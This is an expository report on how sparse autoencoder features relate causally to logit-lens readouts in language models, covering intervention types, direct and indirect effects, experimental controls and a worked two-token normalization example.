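# Causal relations between sparse autoencoder features and logit-lens readouts in language models

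## What are sparse autoencoder features and logit-lens readouts, and how could one affect the other?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what these numbers encode and how the model uses them. Two of its popular methods describe the same internal state in different ways. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the state as a short list of active features, many of which a person can label, such as one for refrigeration or one for words meaning "your". The logit lens converts the state at a given layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the model's last.

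Suppose the refrigeration feature is active and "freezer" ranks near the top of the logit-lens readout. Whether the feature caused this ranking depends on which layers the feature and the scores come from, and on what happens to the scores when somebody changes the feature.

### The state that both methods describe

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. In slightly different symbols, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

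$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the output of an attention layer, which can bring in information from earlier positions, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column $w_v$ for each token $v$:

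$$\pi = \mathrm{Norm}(h^{L})\,W_U, \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sigma(h)}\,G$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the root-mean-square size of the entries of $h$, and $G$ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. This normalization is called RMSNorm. GPT-2, an older model common in this literature, uses a similar normalization that also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. In the largest GPT-2, $h$ has 1,600 entries and $\pi$ has 50,257.

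The entries of $\pi$ are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a change in one raw logit means little by itself. McGrath and colleagues remove any such constant by subtracting the average logit before they measure anything. Other researchers remove it by using the difference between two tokens' logits.

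### Sparse autoencoders

The 1,600 numbers are hard to interpret one by one. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more features than it has separate directions for, so it packs them into overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, likely explains why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

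An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It has a dictionary of directions much larger than the stream is wide, and it approximates each activation with only a few of them:

$$z = \phi(h\,W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad h = \hat h + \varepsilon$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and the rule $\phi$ sets most of these scores to zero. The result is the sparse code $z$. Each feature $i$ has an activation $z_i$ that varies with the context and a fixed decoder direction $d_i$. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the model's activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes $\varepsilon$ explicitly, so the decomposition is exact.

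Sparsity does real work here. With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write one vector as a weighted sum, and most of them would use thousands of features at once. Training therefore usually minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $S$ penalises codes with many active features and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, the two terms pull against each other: for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code typically means a worse reconstruction.

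The common variants differ mainly in the rule $\phi$:

- ReLU keeps every positive score. Its usual penalty, the sum of the activations, also shrinks the activations that it ought to leave alone.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest scores at each position and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ positions, so that some positions get more features than others. After training, a single threshold replaces the batch rule.
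- JumpReLU keeps a score, unaltered, only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature: $\phi(s) = s$ if $s > \theta_i$, and zero otherwise.

The choice of activation function matters for causal experiments because it determines whether changing one feature's score can affect another feature's activation. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's activation depends only on its own score. TopK keeps only the highest-scoring features, so a change that raises one score can switch another feature off. The public TopK SAEs that Li (2026) studies in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* keep only 16 of 32,768 features at each position of Pythia-70M, a small research model.

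In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations, but this share can understate how much the model relies on $\varepsilon$. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, it preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, relative to a baseline in which they set the whole activation to zero. By the stricter comparison they preferred, the model with the substitution predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. So a good deal of what the model uses can be in the error term, where editing features cannot change it.

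Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair: an encoder column, which reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes when it is active. Because reading and writing are separate operations, a feature could respond to refrigeration in the text but write a direction that has no obvious connection with refrigeration words.

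### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's last two steps to a state that has not finished its journey:

$$R^{\ell} = \mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})\,W_U$$

The vector $R^{\ell}$ is the readout at layer $\ell$, and at the last layer it is the model's own logits. McGrath and colleagues trace the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. In that experiment, early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, middle layers gave sensible candidates, and late layers refined them.

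Training does not require a model's intermediate states to be readable. A plausible reason the logit lens works is that each layer adds a modest change to a shared vector, so intermediate states tend to stay in roughly the coordinates that the unembedding matrix uses. This is not guaranteed, so the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first apply a fitted map that takes the state towards the final layer. The drawback is that the text used for fitting can change the top tokens.

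A readout also scores tokens rather than meanings. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens put "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". But every sense of "bug" shares one set of weights in $W_U$, so the score alone cannot distinguish the software sense from the insect sense.

There are two quite different uses of the same arithmetic, and papers do not always keep them apart. One reads a whole activation $h^{\ell}$ and gives a different answer for each context. The other feeds in a single decoder direction:

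$$P_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

This is the feature's vocabulary projection. It can be computed from the weights of the SAE and the model, without any input text. For one feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng list "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among the top tokens.

The two uses are connected. Put the SAE's decomposition of $h$ into the lens, and the score of token $v$ becomes

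$$R_v = \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\Big(\sum_i z_i\, d_i G w_v \;+\; b_{\mathrm{dec}} G w_v \;+\; \varepsilon\, G w_v\Big)$$

Apart from scale, the readout of a whole state is the sum of the active features' vocabulary projections, weighted by their activations, plus the contributions of the bias and the reconstruction error. So if the refrigeration feature is strongly active, it must raise "freezer" in the readout of that same state.

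### Which can cause which

Because of that identity, agreement between a feature and a readout at the same layer is little evidence about causation. Both are functions of the same vector, and neither comes before the other. If a researcher subtracts the refrigeration feature from $h^{\ell}$ and applies the lens to the edited vector, the readout for "freezer" drops by the amount the formula above gives, with a small correction for the change in $\sigma(h)$. The drop would be the same even if no later layer received the edited vector.

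Some same-layer agreement is only a correlation across contexts. A feature may be active whenever "freezer" scores high because it tends to occur alongside other features that raise that token's score, while its own decoder direction contributes nothing.

A same-layer formula can miss part of an edit's effect on a readout from a later layer. Editing a feature at layer $\ell$ changes the residual stream there, which feeds into the attention and MLP layers above and may change their outputs. Features and readouts at those layers can then change too. Attention can also carry the change to later token positions, but the edit cannot affect earlier positions or earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues point out that a measurement that is not downstream of the edit must stay exactly the same, which gives experimenters a way to check their code.

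Computing a logit-lens readout at an intermediate layer does not affect the model's features, because it only multiplies a copy of the residual stream vector and leaves the model's own computation unchanged. Only the last layer's readout has an effect, because the model's next token comes from those logits and then becomes part of its input. One can push an intermediate state along the direction of the "freezer" column of $W_U$ and see which features respond, but the push causes both their response and the change in the readout. Similarly, "the feature changed the readout" is shorthand for saying that the feature changed the residual stream and the lens was applied to a later state of it.

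### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention sets a variable inside the model to a chosen value, whatever value the model would have computed, and lets the rest of the computation run. The notation $do(z_i = \tilde z_i)$ comes from the theory of causal inference. For a feature at layer $\ell$ it amounts to

$$do(z_i = \tilde z_i): \quad h^{\ell} \;\rightarrow\; h^{\ell} + (\tilde z_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

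Setting $\tilde z_i = 0$ is zero-ablation. There are other edits, and other places to put them.

Let $y(x)$ be the outcome of interest on input $x$: a logit, a difference between two logits, a score in a later readout. The total effect compares the run with the edit to the run without it:

$$\mathrm{TE} = y\big(x \mid do(z_i = \tilde z_i)\big) - y(x)$$

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They note that language models don't have this problem, because researchers can run a model on the same sentence as many times as they like, with and without an intervention.

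The direct effect is the part that reaches the outcome without any later layer altering it. To isolate it, a researcher makes the edit but holds every later attention and MLP output at its value from the unedited run:

$$\mathrm{DE} = y\big(x \mid do(z_i = \tilde z_i),\; a^{k} = a^{k}(x),\; m^{k} = m^{k}(x)\ \text{for all}\ k > \ell\big) - y(x)$$

With the later layers frozen, the residual stream carries the edit unchanged to the final layer. If the researcher also freezes the scale of the final normalization, the direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is $(\tilde z_i - z_i)\, d_i G w_v / \sigma(h^{L})$, which is a rescaled version of the feature's vocabulary projection. The projection therefore gives the edit's direct causal effect, up to scale, but leaves out how later layers would respond.

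What they do in response is the indirect effect, which the definitions here take as the remainder:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the refrigeration feature has an activation of 10 and each unit directly adds 0.2 to the logit of "freezer". Removing the feature then has a direct effect of −2. If a later MLP was adding 1.5 to that logit in response to the feature, and stops when the feature is removed, the total effect is −3.5. If a later attention layer instead compensates by adding 1.2, the total effect is −0.8, and an experimenter who measured only the total effect might conclude that the feature hardly mattered. Such compensation is plausible in real models. McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, both by unembedding a layer's output and by ablating it, and the two measures correlated poorly outside the late layers.

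Instead of subtracting the direct effect from the total, one could measure the indirect effect separately by blocking the direct path and letting the later layers react. In a nonlinear network, the direct effect and an indirect effect measured this way need not add up to the total. Vig and colleagues found that the two roughly did in their study of gender bias, and called this surprising.

Papers use these terms differently. Vig and colleagues treat a change to the prompt, such as replacing "nurse" with "man", as the cause, and a neuron as a mediator that passes on some of its effect. They call any effect that passes through the neuron "indirect". Marks and colleagues keep that usage, so what they call a feature's indirect effect is its total effect as defined above. In this report, the cause is always the edit to the feature.

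Measuring a total effect exactly takes a fresh run of the model for every feature. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which traces the upstream causes of a later SAE feature and not of an output token, has nearly 600,000 candidates to search. The standard shortcut multiplies the size of the edit by the gradient of the outcome:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}} = (\tilde z_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}$$

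Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for all features at once. Because the gradient runs back through the later layers, the number approximates the total effect, not just the direct one. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most features of Pythia-70M, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. For those components, they instead averaged the gradient over ten points along the edit.

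The approximation is linear around the unedited state, so it fails where the model or the measurement is sharply nonlinear. TopK features are a bad case. When the outcome is itself a feature at the next layer, the usual calculation keeps the features that were selected before the edit and adjusts their activations. Li zeroed single features in five public pairs of SAEs and found that the selection at the next layer changed 74 to 89% of the time. A newly selected feature jumps from zero to well above zero, but the calculation predicts no change for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats such scores as a shortlist to check by actual ablation or patching (swapping in a value from another run), which seems about right.

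### Four claims about a feature

Statements like "this is the refrigeration feature" tend to bundle together several claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature detects something, meaning that its activation is high when refrigeration is in the text and low otherwise. Examples of text can establish this claim but nothing stronger. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started at this level in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*. They had thousands of short texts rated for how story-like they were, then selected the SAE features whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the rating. They found 1,211 such features in Llama-3.1-8B.

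Showing that a feature affects the output requires an intervention and a comparison to rule out the possibility that any similar edit would cause the same damage. Liu and colleagues ablated the 1,211 features together, and the model's prediction errors rose more on texts rated as more story-like. The correlation between the rise in errors and the rating was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random sets of the same number of features. This result shows that the set has a causal effect but, as they acknowledge, does not show that any particular feature in it matters.

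A feature can affect the output without having a predictable effect. An effect is predictable if someone could state its direction and rough size beforehand from the feature's label, its vocabulary projection or its effect on other prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt may have a coherent role, yet removing it lowers the logit for "enlarged" in one prompt and for an unrelated word in the next. For this reason, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, separate what a feature detects, whether it matters causally and how its effects vary across contexts. When they removed the same feature in many contexts, the changes in the logits seldom lined up along one direction.

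A feature's effect should also be specific, which matters most to people who want to use features for control. Amplifying the refrigeration feature might reliably raise "freezer" but also reliably ruin the sentence's grammar. To rule that out, an experimenter has to measure things that were not supposed to change. The narrative study used OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, for this purpose, and ablating the narrative features did not impair performance on it the way it impaired story completion. The random feature sets would have been weaker evidence by themselves, because Liu and colleagues drew them from the full pool of features and matched them in number, which does not guarantee that the random features were as active as the narrative ones or that removing them disturbed the residual stream as much.

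## How are interventions on a feature placed and controlled?

Saying that experimenters "suppressed the refrigeration feature" leaves most of the experiment undescribed. They might have set the feature's activation to zero wherever it was active, or pushed every token's state in the direction opposite to the feature's. They might also have edited an early layer or a late one, and all of the text or only part of it. These edits can have different effects, so a finding about a feature's effect is specific to the edit used.

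### The operations

Almost every edit in this literature replaces $h^{\ell}$ with $h^{\ell} + \delta\, d_i$, and these edits differ in how the experimenter chooses $\delta$. In the table, $z_i$ is the activation the SAE computes for the current text $x$, and $d_i$ has length 1.

| Operation | $\delta$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-z_i$ | Does the outcome depend on the feature being active here? |
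| Partial suppression | $-\beta z_i$, with $0 < \beta < 1$ | Does the effect grow steadily as the feature weakens? |
| Mean-ablation | $\bar z_i - z_i$ | Does it matter that the feature is more active here than on average? |
| Clamping | $c - z_i$ | What happens if the feature has the same activation everywhere? |
| Adding (steering) | $\alpha$ | Which way does a push along this direction move the outcome? |
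| Patching | $z_i(x') - z_i(x)$ | How much of the difference between two prompts runs through this feature? |

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation hardly differ for a rare feature. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) uses a feature that is active on 0.007% of tokens and has a maximum recorded activation of 4.77, so its mean over all tokens is below 0.0004. The choice between the two methods matters for a feature that is active on most tokens, because zero is an unusual value for that feature.

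Adding and clamping are nearly the same edit while the feature is inactive. They differ once the model starts to write about the concept, because the new text activates the feature by itself. Adding then raises the activation further, whereas clamping holds it at $c$.

Subtracting a fixed multiple of a feature's direction differs from ablating the feature, although papers call both "suppression". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppress a feature by adding a negative multiple of its direction at every token. Where the feature is inactive, there is nothing to remove, but the edit still moves the state to a point that the feature itself could not produce, since SAE activations are normally zero or positive.

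An advantage of patching is that the model actually computed the new value, though on another prompt. To test whether the refrigeration feature explains why "She put the milk in the" and "She put the book in the" have different continuations, one would copy the feature's activation from the first prompt into the second at the matching token. This requires prompts that line up token by token.

After any of these operations, encoding the edited state again may not give the intended feature activations. The edit changes the encoder score of feature $j$ by $\delta$ times the dot product of $d_i$ with feature $j$'s encoder column, so an "ablated" feature may still be slightly active, and the activations of its neighbours may shift. Encoding the edited state again takes little compute and shows whether the activations changed as intended.

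### Layer, tokens and phase

The layer where a feature is edited determines how much of the network the edit can affect. An edit at layer 5 of 32 can change the outputs of dozens of later attention and MLP layers, whereas an edit to the final state has only a direct effect.

A feature's label is seldom enough to determine which layer to intervene on. Louapre found Eiffel Tower features at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with an available SAE, from layer 3 to layer 27. He chose layer 15, following the common view that early features respond to particular words, middle ones to more abstract concepts, and late ones to the tokens the model is about to produce. That view is a rule of thumb, and he did not compare individual features across layers.

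The choice of token positions matters because attention lets later layers use information from earlier positions. If an experimenter ablates the refrigeration feature only at the final position, later layers can still get information about refrigeration from the position where the text mentioned a fridge. A null result would then show only that the model did not need the feature at the final position. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, edit the positions where the feature is active and average the effect over them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edit every position, including the formatting tokens of the chat template and each token that the model generates. An experimenter can also edit only the generated tokens, which leaves the model's processing of the prompt intact.

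Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so an intervention can be limited to one of these phases. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained a TopK SAE on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They selected the three features with the largest total activation on easy mathematics problems and intervened on them one at a time. They multiplied the feature's activation by $1-\beta$, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, only while the model was generating inside its thinking block.

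Suppressing feature 28634 made the output 454% longer and raised the rate of phrases such as "wait" and "let me" by 34 per 1,000 tokens. Suppressing feature 4416 lowered that rate by 19 per 1,000 tokens. With any of the three features suppressed, the model almost never gave its answer in the required boxed format.

General damage to the model is hard to square with the opposite signs for features 28634 and 4416, but it more easily explains the missing boxes. Cheng and colleagues picked the most active features, so each edit removed a lot from the residual stream, and they describe no comparison with other features of similar activation. They conclude that reasoning and formatting share representations. That may be true, but an output more than five times its normal length might also reach the length limit before it gives an answer.

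An edit made only in the thinking block can still affect the answer by two routes. The answer follows text that the edit changed, and later tokens attend to keys and values (the stored vectors through which attention reads earlier positions) computed from edited states. To separate the two routes, one could give the altered chain of thought to the unedited model as plain text and see whether the boxed answer returns.

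### How strong the edit should be

A steering coefficient of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale their coefficients to its average length, which is about 1,577 at the layer they steer in Qwen3-1.7B but only 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The other common scale is the feature's maximum activation on ordinary text. The first scale measures how large the edit is relative to the residual stream vector, and the second measures how far the edit pushes the feature beyond its normal range, so they can lead to very different choices of coefficient.

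Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demo in which Anthropic amplified one feature until its model Claude 3 Sonnet answered as if it were the Golden Gate Bridge. He used an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic had reported coefficients of 5 to 10 times the maximum observed activation, which would be roughly 25 to 50 for this feature, but above 20 the model produced almost nothing but gibberish.

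So he tried coefficients from 0 to 14, adding the feature's decoder direction at each setting and generating answers to 50 ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. He combined the ratings with their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

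Steering had almost no effect at strengths below 5. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and instruction-following fell. The change was fairly abrupt around 7 to 9, or half the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer. Beyond that range, the model stopped mentioning the tower and repeated fragments such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little under twice the feature's maximum recorded activation.

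Even a coefficient of 8.5 was a compromise between prompts. When the model was asked "Who are you?", its output described it as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and became repetitive at 11. For a request for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and the output clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre then tested 8.5 on 400 other instructions. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, calculated for each answer and then averaged, was 0.44, against 1.67 for an unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower. The harmonic mean of the three averages would be about 1.0. The reported figure is much lower because a zero on any one measure makes an answer's harmonic mean zero, and many answers must have scored zero on at least one.

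He also tried clamping the feature to 8.5, which produced more mentions of the tower than adding did, with no loss of fluency, although he notes that clamping had been less effective on Gemma models in AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features together, across several layers, helped only slightly, perhaps because the features were redundant. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens made the text more fluent. Both can improve a chatbot, but they change how tokens are picked from the model's output, so an experiment on the feature's effect should leave them out or apply them to the baseline too.

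Under the logit lens, this feature's highest-scoring tokens include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all with tiny scores, and none is obviously about the tower. The steered model still wrote about the tower, presumably because later layers responded to the edit.

A typical detector can miss a loss of fluency. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used one that flags very short outputs, a word repeated six times in a row, and long runs of one character. In one steering condition it flagged nothing because the model was repeating phrases rather than single words, although the variety of words had fallen to about a third of baseline and every completion was repetitive in some way. They therefore compare the ratio of distinct words to total words with the same ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so the comparison needs outputs of similar length.

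### The reconstruction error

The formulas above edit $h$ directly. An experimenter can instead run the whole state through the SAE, change one activation and give the model the decoded result. The model then receives

$$\hat h + \delta\, d_i \;=\; h + \delta\, d_i - \varepsilon$$

This removes the reconstruction error along with whatever it does to the feature. With $\delta = 0$ the feature does not change at all, and the output changes anyway. Write $y(h)$ for the outcome when the rest of the model runs from state $h$. The measured change is then a sum of two parts:

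$$y(\hat h + \delta d_i) - y(h) = \big[y(\hat h + \delta d_i) - y(\hat h)\big] + \big[y(\hat h) - y(h)\big]$$

The second bracket does not depend on the feature, so it is the same for every feature the experimenter tests on that text. For a weak feature, it could easily be larger than the first bracket. This is a serious problem, because GPT-4 lost a lot of performance when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with a reconstruction.

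One remedy is to add $\varepsilon$ back after decoding. The result is just $h + \delta d_i$, so in practice nobody needs to decode anything. Cho and colleagues do this when they delete a feature by subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from the original state. They then measure

$$y(h + \delta d_i) - y(h)$$

The other remedy is to leave the error out of both runs and report only the first bracket, so the baseline is the model running on the unedited reconstruction. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, a method for comparing one feature's effects across contexts, uses this remedy.

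The two remedies would give the same number if the rest of the model were linear. In a real model they can differ, and the difference indicates how much the feature's effect depends on what the SAE missed. For example, if $\varepsilon$ contains some information about refrigeration, deleting the feature from $h$ may have little effect because the model still has a partial copy of that information. The same feature may look essential when it is deleted from $\hat h$, which doesn't include $\varepsilon$.

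Adding the error back seems the better default for claims about the model, because the comparison is with the model as it normally runs. The reconstruction baseline suits the narrower question of what a feature does when later layers receive only the dictionary's reconstruction, but both of its runs use a model degraded by reconstruction error. Trying both baselines on a sample of features takes little extra work, and a large disagreement would suggest that the dictionary is missing something relevant.

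### Controls

Deleting almost anything from a model's state does some harm, so a control should share every property of the edit that could do harm by itself, except the one under study.

Size is the obvious property to match between a feature and its control. Cho and colleagues study features that respond to a single word, and pair each one with a random feature from the same SAE whose average activation, when active, is within a factor of two. If ablating the word feature does more damage, the length of the deleted vector is unlikely to be the reason. Controls should also be matched on frequency, because an experimenter who ablates a feature throughout a text edits a common feature at many more positions than a rare one, and the changes can accumulate through attention.

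A random direction of equal length rules out a slightly different explanation, that any push of that size would have produced the result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B together, all associated with philosophical or introspective talk. In 7 of 72 completions, the model kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. They then tried 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the stream's length and angle by about as much as the suppression had. Only 6 of 2,400 completions showed the same pattern.

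The random directions still reduced the variety of words to 65% of baseline, so the comparison has to be about the kind or amount of damage. They are probably also a weak control, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions overlaps little with any particular direction that the model uses.

A harder test uses other features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen built five more sets of three features, all active on ordinary tasks, with the same combined length and similarly little overlap. None of the 360 completions from these sets contained the codes, although the sets caused ordinary breakdown more often, in 8 to 54% of outputs against 4% for the original three. This is decent evidence that the pattern is specific to the original three features, but it rests on seven completions, six of them from two prompts.

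Experiments on vocabulary scores need a control for alignment with token embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter the model. Cho and colleagues select features whose decoder directions point towards one token's embedding. In models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, such a direction tends to raise the token's logit by simple arithmetic, so deleting it tends to lower the logit. To show that the selection rule did not produce their result, they compared the selected features with other features that were equally well aligned. The selected features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine combinations of model, SAE and layer.

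Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a feature or coefficient works beyond the examples used to choose it. Liu and colleagues selected their narrative features using about 13,500 texts with machine-generated ratings, then tested them on 394 other texts that people had rated. Louapre held back half of his instructions for the final evaluation.

Testing many features or layers requires a statistical correction. Cho and colleagues ran 208 tests, one for each layer of each combination of model and SAE. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten would be significant even if no feature had an effect. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A related mistake is to treat twelve completions of one prompt as twelve independent trials. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled whole prompts instead of single completions,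 the confidence interval around one rate of 87.5% widened from 79–93% to 77–97%.

### States the model never produces by itself

An edit can leave the residual stream in a state that no text would produce. The feature may be more active than it ever is naturally, active at every token when it normally appears at one, or active without the features that usually accompany it. Later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may be weak evidence of how they normally behave.

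In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the feature's activation never exceeded 4.77 in the recorded data. Steering was applied at every token and had almost no visible effect at coefficients below 5, so all the useful coefficients were above the feature's natural range. The experiment shows that steering along this direction can make the model talk about the Eiffel Tower, but not whether the feature's ordinary activations contribute to that behaviour. Ablating the feature on texts about Paris would test that better.

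Zero-ablation is milder, because most features are zero most of the time. But it can still produce an odd combination of activations, such as a sentence about freezers that activates every related feature except refrigeration. Patching has a similar weakness, since it combines a feature's value from one prompt with the model's state on another.

Researchers should report how much an edit changes the length and direction of the stream, but they can't use these numbers to establish that a state is normal. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study, the three-feature edit and the random directions had almost the same geometry, yet their outputs failed in different ways. A more informative check is to start within the feature's natural range and gradually increase the strength. An effect that is already present at ordinary activations is much better evidence about the model than one that appears only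 at twice the feature's natural maximum.

### A protocol for one intervention

The following procedure measures later features, later readouts and the output from the same edit.

1. Choose the feature, layer and target tokens on one set of prompts, and write down the expected direction of the effect. Keep other prompts for the test.
2. Run the unedited model on fixed text and save the residual stream at every layer. Free generation won't do at this stage, because once the edited model picks a different token the two runs are no longer processing the same text.
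3. Run the same text with $h^{\ell} + \delta d_i$ at the positions where the feature is active, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. Start with zero-ablation, then try a patched value and a few strengths within the natural range.
4. At each later layer, copy the edited stream. Encode one copy with that layer's SAE and apply the logit lens to another. Record the changes in feature activations, in readouts (after subtracting the average logit) and in the final logits. Earlier layers and earlier positions should show no change at all, and neither should anything in a run with $\delta = 0$.
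5. Repeat the edit with the later layers frozen, to separate the direct effect from the indirect one. The stream still carries $\delta d_i$ upwards, so later features and readouts can change even if no layer responds.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with features matched for activation size and frequency, with random directions of equal length and, if the target is a token, with features equally aligned with token embeddings. On a sample, also use the unedited reconstruction as the baseline.
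7. Compare the feature with its controls on the held-out prompts, resampling by prompt and correcting for the number of features, layers and tokens tested.
8. Only then let the model generate freely under the edit, and measure unrelated tasks and the variety of its wording alongside the intended change.

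## Does a feature's projection onto the vocabulary predict what changing it does?

Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary takes far less computation than measuring the feature's effects. If "freezer" is at the top of the refrigeration feature's projection, it is fairly safe to infer that amplifying the feature will make the model write "freezer" when the feature is near the end of the network, but much less so when it is earlier. This is because the projection captures only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

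### The direct effect of adding a direction

Suppose first that the model had no final normalization, so that the logit of token $v$ was just $h\,w_v$. Adding $\delta\, d_i$ to the final state would change it by

$$\Delta \pi_v = \delta\, d_i w_v$$

This doesn't depend on $h$, so the change is the same in every context, and doubling $\delta$ doubles it. Probabilities change less evenly, because softmax exponentiates the logits. The edit multiplies the odds of token $u$ against token $v$ by $\exp(\delta\, d_i (w_u - w_v))$. If an edit of strength 1 doubles the odds of "freezer" over "oven", an edit of strength 5 multiplies them by 32. A feature's weak activations can therefore have little direct effect on the output even when its strong ones determine the next token.

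Real models do normalize. With RMSNorm, the logit after the edit is

$$\pi'_v = \frac{(h + \delta d_i)\,G w_v}{\sigma(h+\delta d_i)} = r\left(\pi_v + \frac{\delta\, d_i G w_v}{\sigma(h)}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma(h)}{\sigma(h+\delta d_i)}$$

So the edit adds the feature's projection, scaled by $\delta/\sigma(h)$, to the logits and then multiplies them all by the same number $r$, which is below 1 if the edit lengthens the state and above 1 if it shortens it. Multiplying by $r$ can't change the order of the tokens, but a smaller $r$ brings their probabilities closer together, as a higher sampling temperature does.

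For a small edit, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\pi_v \approx \frac{\delta}{\sigma(h)}\, d_i G w_v \;-\; \delta\,\frac{h \cdot d_i}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,\pi_v$$

The subtracted term is proportional to the token's current logit, so it affects even tokens that the direction doesn't overlap with. If $d_i$ points partly along $h$, this term pulls every logit towards zero when $d_i$ is added, so a positive logit rises only if the first term is larger.

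Researchers usually normalize the decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng acknowledge that this is an approximation, since the model normalizes the whole state. With RMSNorm, it doesn't change the order of the tokens in the list, but it omits $r$ and the size of the push, which depends on the feature's activation and on $\sigma(h)$.

### A two-token example

A toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog". Their unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all the normalization gains are 1. The state is (3, 4). Dividing it by its root-mean-square size, $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$, gives logits of 0.849 for "cat" and 1.131 for "dog".

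Adding (1, 0) to steer towards "cat" changes the state to (4, 4), which has a size of 4, and both logits become 1.0. The logit of "dog" falls by 0.131, although the direction has no "dog" component. The projection adds 0.283 to "cat" and nothing to "dog", which puts both at 1.131. Multiplying by $r = 0.884$ then brings both down to 1.0.

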